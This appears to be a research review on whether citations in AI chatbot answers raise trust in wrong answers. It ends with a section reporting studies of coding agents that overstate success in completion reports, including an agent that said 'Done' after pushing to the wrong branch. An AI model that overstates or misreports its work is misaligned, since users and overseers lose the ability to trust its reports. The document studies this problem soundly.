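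Those products are now more than three years old, so the current rate of unsupported citations is less certain. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources 97.8 per cent of the time but came fifth in accuracy, at 85.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro did so least often, 84.7 per cent of the time, and came third in accuracy, at 93.7 per cent. The correlation between citation rate and accuracy was not significant, although with six chatbots only a very strong one would have been. The citation rates measure how often a chatbot cited something, not how often the source supported the answer.

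A rate for 2025 could in principle be calculated from the Search Arena labels, but Miroyan and colleagues published the coefficients, not the share of citations in each category. The nine Google answers Li and Aral collected are far too few for an estimate. It would be unwise to assume that the 2023 rate still holds or that the problem has gone away.

Even at the 2023 failure rate, few people would find a bad citation by clicking. If a quarter of citations failed and people opened one on 1 per cent of visits, they would open a bad one about once in 400 visits.

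## Do citations make people accept more wrong answers?

Ratings and votes can't settle whether citations make people accept more wrong answers, because someone can rate an answer as well supported and still reject it. In the best experiment on whether people accept answers, accurate sources made wrong answers seem better justified, but people accepted fewer of those answers. There seems to be no comparable experiment on irrelevant, broken or invented sources, which matter most for the thesis.

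### Accurate sources and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable links, both or neither, and each participant saw each of these four formats once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Participants then submitted their own answer. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere and never told them whether they or Theta had been right.

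| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by 6. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), although the 6-point gain was not significant by itself. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

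Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the bottom two rows are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a 95 per cent interval from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise, so the difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that sources work less well alongside an explanation, but their experiment was too small to rule that out.

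In the top row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. That left unusually many mistakes for the sources to correct, so sources might help less where people's first guesses are better. Even with sources and no explanation, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

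Participants also rated how well Theta justified each answer. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding sources raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, while acceptance fell by 10 points. From the ratings alone, one would probably have concluded that sources made the errors more convincing. This is a good reason not to treat the small gains in trust found by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral as evidence that people would act on more wrong answers.

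### What the sources were like

Kim and colleagues got their sources by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They checked the sources and found them all real and relevant, and generally accurate, though they could not check every statement.

When a wrong answer cites a page with accurate information, the page will often contradict the answer. Such a citation is strictly speaking invalid, but it is the most useful kind of invalid citation for a reader to open, because an unrelated page or a broken link would not give them the right answer. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the linked pages contradicted it.

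The experiment therefore tested only good sources. Kim and colleagues write that junk or broken links would presumably not help, and could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. But in their preliminary study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, one participant became less confident in an answer after finding that some links did not open or were irrelevant. That participant had tried the links, however, which most people in the main experiment did not.

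### How much of the gain came from opening sources?

When a wrong answer had sources, participants opened at least one of them 28 per cent of the time if the answer came without an explanation and 22 per cent of the time if it came with one. The rates for right answers were similar. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance.

Pooling answers with and without explanations, people accepted 80.5 per cent of the wrong answers that had no sources. They accepted 75.8 per cent of those whose sources they left unopened, and 63.0 per cent of those whose sources they opened. Since they opened a source for a quarter of the wrong answers that had any, the total change splits into two parts:

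0.25 × (63.0 − 80.5) + 0.75 × (75.8 − 80.5) = −4.4 − 3.5 = −7.9 points.

The first part covers cases where people opened a source, and the second covers cases where they did not. This arithmetic does not prove cause, because participants chose when to open one and may have done so when they already doubted Theta.

More surprisingly, people who didn't click the links accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people shown answers without links, although the difference of 4.7 points could be chance. If citations persuade people just by being there, those who didn't click should have accepted more. The design should even have favoured the cited answers, because everyone saw some answers with links and some without, and 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because the links were missing.

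People open sources far less often in everyday search. At the 1 per cent click rate that Pew found, a 17.5-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers among those who open a source would lower overall acceptance by less than 0.2 points. Even a very small increase in acceptance among everyone else would cancel that out.

Chatbot users may fall somewhere in between. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people clicked references less often than they hovered over them on every chatbot tested. They looked at references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered about 22 per cent of the time and clicked about 12 per cent. Participants often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, even on systems whose references were less accurate. People also visited few pages in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), and they answered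 health questions correctly less often when the AI Overview was wrong.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Readers can open a source and still miss a problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians had to judge whether each passage supported the system's answer before they could keep or change their own.

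The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Chanda and colleagues looked for harm in the 48 decisions where the physician had started with the right answer and the system was wrong.

| Physician's view of the passages | Changed from wrong to the system's right answer | Kept own right answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the system's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
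| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they did so in 2 of 25. The intervals around the two rates don't overlap, but the numbers are small and each physician contributed several decisions.

The study's design can't establish that the citations caused the errors. The physicians judged the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have seen support in the passages that wasn't there. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. Perhaps even more physicians would have switched to the wrong answer if they had had nothing to check it against.

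It was reasonable to rely on apparent support. On questions rated by three physicians, the system was right 93 per cent of the time when most of them saw a supporting passage and 66 per cent of the time when most didn't. When physicians saw support and changed their answer, they corrected 93 mistakes and introduced 15. But apparent support makes bad advice easier to accept as well as good advice.

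The pilot by Sohn and colleagues comes closer to testing invalid citations because it deliberately paired some answers with unrelated sources. Its six participants rejected most of those answers once they had opened the source. Participants opened the source in 70 per cent of trials when the chatbot began its answer with the warning "I'm not sure", compared with 30 per cent without it.

The warning reduced acceptance from 60.0 to 50.0 per cent when the source was unrelated and from 63.3 to 56.7 per cent when it matched. Each percentage covers 60 trials, so participants accepted six fewer answers with unrelated sources and four fewer with matching ones. The abstract's claim that the warning reduced acceptance for unrelated sources but had little effect for matching ones therefore rests on a difference of two answers.

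Half of the chatbot's answers in the pilot were wrong, but Sohn and colleagues do not report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. The warning may have prevented errors, or it may have made people reject more answers, both right and wrong.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found no sign that people check mainly when an answer is wrong. If they did, a low rate of checking would matter less. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was right half the time. Participants could also search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

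Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to open such pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.92). They were somewhat more likely to open them when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

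This is hard to reconcile with what people say about their own habits. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent said they check answers at least some of the time, and 39 per cent said that important subjects prompt them to check. Both could be true, because the six questions were trivia, such as which man-eating animal is the deadliest, and little depended on the answers. People who ignore every source for such questions may still look up a drug dose.

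The strongest predictor of not checking was trust in chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's survey, by contrast, people who trusted AI answers said they clicked links more often. The results may differ partly because more trusting participants in the experiment did investigate, but by sending the same chatbot more messages. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the questions, so checking may have reduced trust rather than the reverse. Someone who checks six answers and finds three wrong has good reason to report less trust.

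The chatbot had linked to only 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that participants opened. All its initial answers had working links, but people who wanted to check used a search engine instead. Whether a citation was valid could therefore have made little direct difference to these users.

Opening more of these pages did not predict getting the question right when the chatbot was wrong. People who opened a source did better in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the choice of questions can explain this apparent conflict. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which the web is confusing, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. For example, one question was which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The wrong version of the chatbot named Asian elephants, though a study of bottlenose dolphins came five years earlier. Several web pages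 make the same mistake, so opening them would not correct it.

### Errors that people can see without opening anything

Sources may help more when the evidence is already on the screen. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a citation similar to the log citation. Its chatbot analyses records of visits to a shopping website, and each figure in the chatbot's answer points to the recorded steps and results that produced it. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 to +3. One group saw the recorded steps in a panel beside each claim, another saw the code and its output, and a third saw only the claims.

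Every claim in the first experiment was correct. The average rating was 0.93 with no evidence, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the recorded steps. These gains are much larger than those in the experiments on search citations, perhaps because participants could see the relevant figure without clicking. But code raised ratings almost as much as the recorded steps did, even though people who saw code did not report understanding the chatbot's steps significantly better than people who saw no evidence. More than half of the code group were beginners at programming or had never done any. They may have simply matched the number in the claim to the number in the output, a sensible but shallow check.

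In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. In one of them, the chatbot turned a ratio of 1,844 into "over 2,000". Participants rated the wrong claims as less accurate with citations than with code or with no evidence. But the interface had marked both the wrong claim and the conflicting evidence in red, so the result shows that people heed an accurate warning, but not whether they would have noticed the conflict without one. Both experiments measured ratings rather than decisions.

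Making evidence easy to see doesn't always help people catch errors, because its content matters too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that people judged AI answers about as well from retrieved passages as from the full article, but detected fewer errors when they saw an AI-written explanation instead.

### Learning whether the answer was right

People might also recover from a misleading citation if they soon learn the truth. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answers they had seen were right or wrong, and then rated it again. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass.

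Before people learned which answers were right, they rated right and wrong answers almost equally accurate, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. Answers with source icons alone averaged 3.79, the highest of any group, but no difference between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On trust, source icons scored significantly higher than only one alternative, a percentage showing the chatbot's confidence, and the difference was small (0.16 standard deviations). These comparisons pool right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the icons made wrong answers in particular more believable.

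Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator made no significant difference to their trust, while correctness made a difference of almost two standard deviations. This is reassuring about lasting impressions of a chatbot, but less so about decisions, which people usually make before they know the truth. For example, someone may act on the wrong dose of a blood pressure drug before learning that the chatbot made a mistake.

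Feedback also can't explain Kim and colleagues' result, because their participants received none. It might still matter over months of use, if people who repeatedly find that cited answers are wrong learn to discount citations or to open them more often. Warren and colleagues showed each person only one answer, so they could not observe this.

### What is still hard to reconcile

The quality of the sources and the effort needed to check them explain many of the differences between these studies, but not the results for people who left the links unopened. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, this group showed no sign of accepting more wrong answers than people who saw no links. Yet Ding and colleagues, and Li and Aral, found that citations slightly raised trust among participants who mostly did not look at them either. A small gain in stated trust may rarely change a decision. The effect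 on decisions could also be real but too small to detect with 308 people, or hidden because participants chose which links to open.

To settle the matter, an experiment would need to pair right and wrong answers with several kinds of citation, including none, and record what people decide. Chanda and colleagues propose almost exactly this experiment for medical advice. The main obstacle may be sample size. Suppose people accept 75 per cent of wrong answers without a citation, and an irrelevant citation raises this to 80 per cent. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 1,100 independent decisions on wrong answers for each kind of citation. Kim and colleagues had 308 for each version of Theta's answers, and Sohn and colleagues had six participants.

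## Why would a citation that nobody opens persuade?

Most participants in these experiments never opened a source, yet citations seem to have raised their trust a little. The mere presence of a citation may have given them a good reason to believe the answer, or they may have responded to something that only looks like a reason. Readers who were reasoning should adjust their trust when they learn that citations are unreliable, but those who were responding to appearances may not.

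### The offer of evidence

A car salesman who says "the service history is in the glovebox, have a look" takes a risk if the glovebox is empty. An honest salesman doesn't take that risk, so he should make the offer more often than a dishonest one. The offer is therefore some evidence of honesty, even if the buyer never opens the glovebox. A reader can treat an unopened citation as evidence that an answer is right in the same way, provided that right answers have citations more often than wrong ones.

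Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much she can learn. Suppose 80 per cent of a chatbot's answers are right, and citations appear on 90 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Then

P(right | cited) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.84 ≈ 0.86.

A reader who sees a citation but doesn't open it should raise her confidence in the answer from 80 to 86 per cent. By the same formula, an answer without a citation is right only half the time (0.08 / 0.16). In this example, a missing citation should lower confidence much more than a present one raises it, so if readers trust cited answers more than uncited ones, the difference could come mostly from suspicion of the uncited ones. Some participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues wrote that they had rejected answers because the links were missing.

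If the chatbot instead attaches a citation to every answer, both rates become 100 per cent, and the formula gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), which is the original 80 per cent. The reader then can't use the presence of a citation to judge which answers are right. A citation multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two rates. That ratio was 1.5 in the first example, which moved the odds from 4 to 1 up to 6 to 1, but here it is 1, so the odds stay the same.

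It is unclear whether AI systems attach citations to correct answers more often than to wrong ones. A human author who invents a source risks her reputation, but a language model can invent a reference as easily as it can give a real one. Search tools might find fewer pages to attach to wrong answers, but the AI search engine that Kim and colleagues used supplied real, relevant sources even for those.

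A reader might also reason well from out-of-date experience. If she learned what citations mean from textbooks and newspapers, she may assume a ratio of 1.5 for a chatbot whose true ratio is 1. This mistake would explain why random citations might raise trust among people who don't open them, since unopened they look the same as valid ones. It would also explain why Ding and colleagues found no significant difference between one citation and five, because one link is enough to expose a false claim.

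### When a check is worth the trouble

This inference explains why an unopened citation might persuade, but not why it stays unopened. For that, we need to compare the cost of a check with its likely benefit. Let p be the reader's belief that the claim is right, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from accepting a wrong claim, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

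(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Suppose a reader needs 3 minutes (c) to check a claim, a check finds 80 per cent of errors (d), and each error she accepts wastes 20 minutes (L). If she thinks the claim is 80 per cent likely to be correct, checking saves an expected 0.20 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2 minutes, so she should check. At 86 per cent, it saves about 2.2 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so she shouldn't. The break-even probability is 1 − c/(dL), or about 81 per cent. A link that raises her confidence from 80 to 86 per cent therefore removes her reason to check, even though it makes checking possible.

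Her decision not to check can be sensible. If 86 of 100 cited answers are right and she never checks, she loses 20 minutes to each of the 14 wrong ones, or 280 minutes in total. Checking all 100 would take 300 minutes, and she would lose another 56 to the errors she missed. She saves 76 minutes by accepting 14 wrong answers, which is overreliance but also a good use of her time. If the chatbot cites everything and only 80 answers are right, she loses 400 minutes by never checking and 380 by always checking, so acting on her false premise loses her 20 minutes per hundred answers. If each error wasted two hours instead, checking would save time whether 86 or 80 of the answers were right.

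The formula also helps explain why people check so little in experiments. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues received a flat payment and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer, so L was close to zero. Checking is also less worthwhile when other web pages repeat the same mistake, as some did in the study by Yazan and colleagues, because this lowers d.

Citing a false source is risky only if somebody checks. If no reader opens the links, a dishonest author can cite anything without risk, and citations no longer help readers tell right claims from wrong ones. Newspaper readers can benefit from the few who do check, because everyone sees the same article and a complaint can lead to a correction. A chatbot often writes an answer for one person, and if she doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

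### Trust as not monitoring

Ding and colleagues explain their results with two other theories. One is "trust as anti-monitoring", which they take from the philosopher Annette Baier. On this view, we show that we trust someone by watching them less. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, starts from the problem that she can't always guard her stamp collection herself and must sometimes leave it with other people. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she recalls that her first approximation to a definition of trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She adds that people needn't choose deliberately to accept this vulnerability, or even think about the possibility of betrayal. For someone who never thinks of opening a link, this is a better description than a calculation in minutes.

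The lower ratings among people who checked citations fit this view, but the cost formula predicts them too, because a low p makes checking worthwhile. Ding and colleagues also predicted that being able to check would raise trust even among people who don't check. This doesn't follow from the idea that trusting means watching less. A link lets a distrustful reader check a claim, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to trust it. To conclude "this is probably right" from "I could check this", she needs something like the salesman inference.

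Baier thought trust could go wrong through constant checking or through refusing to check for fear of giving offence, according to *Baier's Hume*, a book chapter on her work. In her Tanner Lectures, published as *Trust*, she also describes trust as including a belief in the other person's goodwill and competence. A reader can easily judge a chatbot competent, but it is less clear what it would mean to count on its goodwill.

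The other theory is social proof, the tendency to follow what other people do or approve of. Ding and colleagues treat a citation as a sign that some source endorses the answer. The author of the cited page has usually never seen the answer, but a reader might still take the page as support. If citations worked mainly as endorsements, five citations should raise trust more than one, but the experiment found no clear sign of that. The ratings from earlier users that Li and Aral displayed are closer to real social proof and changed trust more than twice as much as citations did.

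### Empty reasons

Perhaps a citation persuades readers simply because it looks like support, without their inferring anything from it. The best-known evidence for this kind of response is an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a university library and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty reason or a real one. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if she had more.

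| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues conclude that people habitually grant small favours to anyone who gives a reason, and consider whether the reason is good only when the favour is larger. If people treat citations the same way, a bad citation would persuade as well as a good one until the stakes rise. The cost formula also predicts more checking at high stakes, so an experiment that varied only the stakes would not show whether readers were following a habit or calculating whether to check.

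The copier result is much weaker than its fame suggests. The three small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pools the small and big favours and gets compliance rates of 37.5 per cent with no reason, 50 per cent with an empty reason and 62.5 per cent with a real one. The gain from an empty reason is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be chance. For small favours alone, the gain is 33 points with a standard error of 14, but this is one of many comparisons the researchers could have picked out.

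Attempts to repeat the study had mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three similar studies at copying machines. In one, people complied less often when the experimenter said she didn't want to wait than when she said she felt really sick, so the content of the reason mattered. The other two did not reproduce the original result, although Folkes had changed the wording. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the pattern of compliance but argued that compliance is a poor measure of mindlessness. This seems right, since a person may consciously decide to let a stranger go first because the stranger was polite enough to offer some explanation.

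Langer and colleagues also posted a pointless questionnaire to physicians and to people from the telephone directory. Physicians returned 55 per cent when the covering letter took a form they were presumably used to and 32 per cent when it didn't. People from the directory showed no such preference (20 and 37 per cent). If people likewise learn to respect citations by reading texts that contain them, citations should raise trust most among the well educated. Li and Aral instead found a larger effect among people without a degree. This is slight evidence against habit as an explanation, and against the idea that readers carry over expectations from human writing, though graduates may also know more about how chatbots fail.

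### Placebo explanations

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the copier idea on software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch despite her dislike. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

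Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. Median trust ratings were also mostly higher with either kind of explanation than without one. However, with ten people per group, the difference between zero and four is not statistically significant on a standard exact test (p = 0.09).

The placebo also had some content. Users read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". If true, this was relevant, because the imaginary mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her results too much. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her. They may have believed an unsupported claim, but they were responding to its content, not just to the word "since".

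A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI system's prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but bogus explanation than when it gave none. An explanation can put people off if they read it and disagree, which can't happen with a link they don't open.

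### Photographs that prove nothing

Psychologists have better evidence that irrelevant material can make claims seem true. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of little-known celebrities, some with a photograph. Some students quickly judged whether "This famous person is alive" was true, and others judged "This famous person is dead". Photographs made people more likely to answer "true" to either claim, so the photographs can't have worked as evidence that the person was alive. Written descriptions of the photographs had a similar effect. In another experiment, a photograph of macadamia nuts made people more likely to believe that macadamias are in the same evolutionary family as peaches.

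Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, tested two explanations for why a photograph can make a claim more believable. People might take the photograph as tentative evidence, assuming there was a reason to include it. Or the photograph might make the claim easier to picture, and people mistake that ease for truth. The researchers used claims such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". If people take photographs as evidence, a picture of either shrimp or roses should make this claim more believable. But people begin such comparisons with the thing named first, so a picture of roses should make the claim harder to process.

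The results supported the ease-of-processing explanation. In the first experiment, with 603 people, a picture of the item named first raised acceptance from 53 to 58 per cent, while a picture of the other item lowered it. Across the two experiments, the gain appeared only when the first item was hard to picture without help, and the loss only when the first item was easy to picture.

This mechanism probably doesn't explain much of the effect of citations. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, a citation was a small numeral, which doesn't help anyone picture anything, though named sources or page titles might. People also present citations explicitly as evidence, so the explanation that failed for photographs is much more natural for citations.

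*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman and colleagues, 2015) reports eight further experiments. Related photographs raised belief when each person saw some claims with photographs and some without, while unrelated ones had no effect or lowered belief. In the last two experiments, with 301 people each, every person saw only one kind of claim (with related photographs, with unrelated photographs or without any), and neither effect appeared. Ding and colleagues, and Li and Aral, also compared groups that saw only cited or only uncited answers, yet they found a gain. If that gain is real, it also suggests that citations work differently from photographs.

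Fenn and colleagues (2013) report in *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* that the photograph effect lasts beyond the first few seconds. But Bogart, Loftus and colleagues found in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect* that photographs did not increase "true" responses in a study of misleading information.

### Persuasive explanations that people read

Another possibility is that material accompanying an AI answer persuades people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) reported this for reasoning traces, the text that some models generate before they answer. (These differ from an agent's trace, which records its actions.) Five groups of 25 people, all of whom had finished high school, judged AI answers to eight hard science and mathematics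 problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

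Palod and colleagues state in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. Their figures don't support this for reasoning traces. With traces, acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed the same. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was lower with traces (41.9 per cent) than with no explanation (47.3 per cent). People who saw traces judged the answers correctly as often as people who saw arguments on both sides.

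One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but by only 3.8 points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, even before allowing for several judgements from each person. Both this rise and the 7-point drop with two-sided arguments could therefore be chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, is better evidence for the general idea.

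More suggestively, people accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't, but they judged more accurately when they didn't (67 per cent correct, against 56). They may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer, so we can't tell whether the trace persuaded them. These participants also had the text in front of them, whereas someone who doesn't open a link sees no argument that could convince them. This explanation therefore applies better to evidence that people see on the screen.

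### Telling an inference from a mistake

Under the salesman inference, it is reasonable to be persuaded by an unopened citation, at least if right answers carry more citations than wrong ones. Relying on social proof can also be reasonable if the source supports the answer. People make a mistake if they respond to the look of a citation or to how easily they can picture a claim. Baier's account and the cost formula are neutral on whether the persuasion is reasonable, because they only describe when people stop checking.

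An experiment could test whether people trust cited answers because they infer accuracy from citations or out of habit. Participants would practise judging answers and learn after each one whether it was right. For one group, citations would appear on 90 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. For another, they would appear on 84 per cent of both. With 80 per cent of answers right, both groups would see the same number of citations and errors. Only the first group should go on trusting cited answers more if people reason from what citations predict, but both groups should if people trust citations out of habit.

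A third group could see the first group's rates swapped, with citations on 60 per cent of right answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones. Cited answers would then be right 73 per cent of the time and uncited answers 94 per cent, so people who reason from experience should come to trust cited answers less.

Habits can also change with practice, so a gain in trust that faded slowly could come from either habit or reasoning. Researchers could test this more quickly by telling people at the start that the links came from other people's questions and would appear equally often on right and wrong answers. People who treat the citation as evidence should stop giving it weight at once, while a habit would probably last longer.

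None of the experiments on AI answers did this. Warren and colleagues came closest by showing source icons that could not be clicked, which did not significantly raise trust. This result is consistent with people valuing citations because they can check them. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and participants may have assumed that the icons would work in the real product.

Even if people treat a citation as evidence that an answer is right, they may misjudge how strong that evidence is. To find out, researchers would need to know how often cited and uncited answers from the same product are right. Ding and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of their answers, and Li and Aral showed the same nine answers with and without citations, so neither experiment can show whether the extra trust would be justified in ordinary use.

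## How do agents' completion reports mislead when the logs are genuine?

How much a log citation should reassure a programmer depends on how often completion reports are wrong and whether the wrong ones could cite genuine logs. Three studies from autumn 2026 suggest that agents often claim more than their logs support. Usually the agent has done real work and left a genuine log, but has concluded too much from it.

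### How often reports go beyond the record

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers had agreed to share. They took one work report from each session where possible, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second verified the result. They found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 per cent. For a sample of this size, the 95 per cent interval is about 33 to 42 per cent.

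The researchers call a claim unfaithful if it conflicts with the records or goes further than the records can support. Some of these claims may still be true. If an agent tests a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and then promises that it will start normally, the claim is unfaithful even if the plugin does start. The definition also covers wrong counts and mistaken explanations of bugs, so 37 per cent is not the rate of false completion claims. The researchers also left some claims unresolved and may have missed others.

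Single claims were more reliable than whole reports. Yang and colleagues tested their detection software on 2,356 claims, and the accuracy scores they published imply that about 480 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

How often agents falsely report success varies a great deal with the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani found that customer-service agents did so in 616 of 9,876 runs, about 6 per cent. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents submitted their work when they believed it met the request, but the work for 16 to 34 per cent of requests, depending on the model, failed hidden tests. On small tasks the problem can almost disappear. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran 14 agent set-ups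 12 times each and reports that most of them never took a shortcut and then called the job done.

### The claims that users caught

Yang and colleagues built a second collection to learn what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. They started from 1,221 annotations by Tang, Chen and colleagues, who had searched 20,574 sessions for places where a developer objected to something the agent did (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. After checking the records, they could classify 339 claims.

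| Type of problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A to-do list reported as growing from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A guess about why audio was silent, stated as the established cause |
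| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix reported as part of a set of changes that the project had accepted an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a claim could have more than one problem. Outright invention of work seems uncommon, since only 13 of the 339 claims were wrong about whether or when an action took place, or what it changed.

A claim entered this collection only if a user noticed a problem and said so in the chat, and the agent then conceded the point, so the collection is not a random sample of unfaithful claims. Someone who restarts a program and meets the same error will probably complain, but someone who reads a passing result from an older version of the code may see nothing wrong. Misattributed evidence could therefore be more common than 8.3 per cent. The collection also misses problems that developers fix themselves without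 challenging the agent. Yang and colleagues do not break down their random sample by type, though doing so would have shown how much this selection matters.

Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 per cent of the problems developers raised, and that its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026. But problems of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so the growing share doesn't show that inaccurate reports became more frequent.

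### The wrong branch and the older commit

In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. A contributor had opened it from a fork, a personal copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed (uploaded) the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch, or line of development, in the main project, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's second push also failed to update the pull request. It then found the fork and delivered the work.

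Suppose the agent had cited its logs, as Codex did in 2025. One citation would have shown 225 passing tests and another a successful push. These would have supported the narrow claims "the tests pass" and "I pushed the branch", but not "Done". Git, the program that handles such uploads, normally prints the address and branch it has pushed to, so the cited lines might well have contained a clue. But a reader would also have needed to know which branch the pull request tracked, and the push log doesn't record that. The user caught the error by looking at the pull request itself, and reading the agent's test logs could not have replaced that check.

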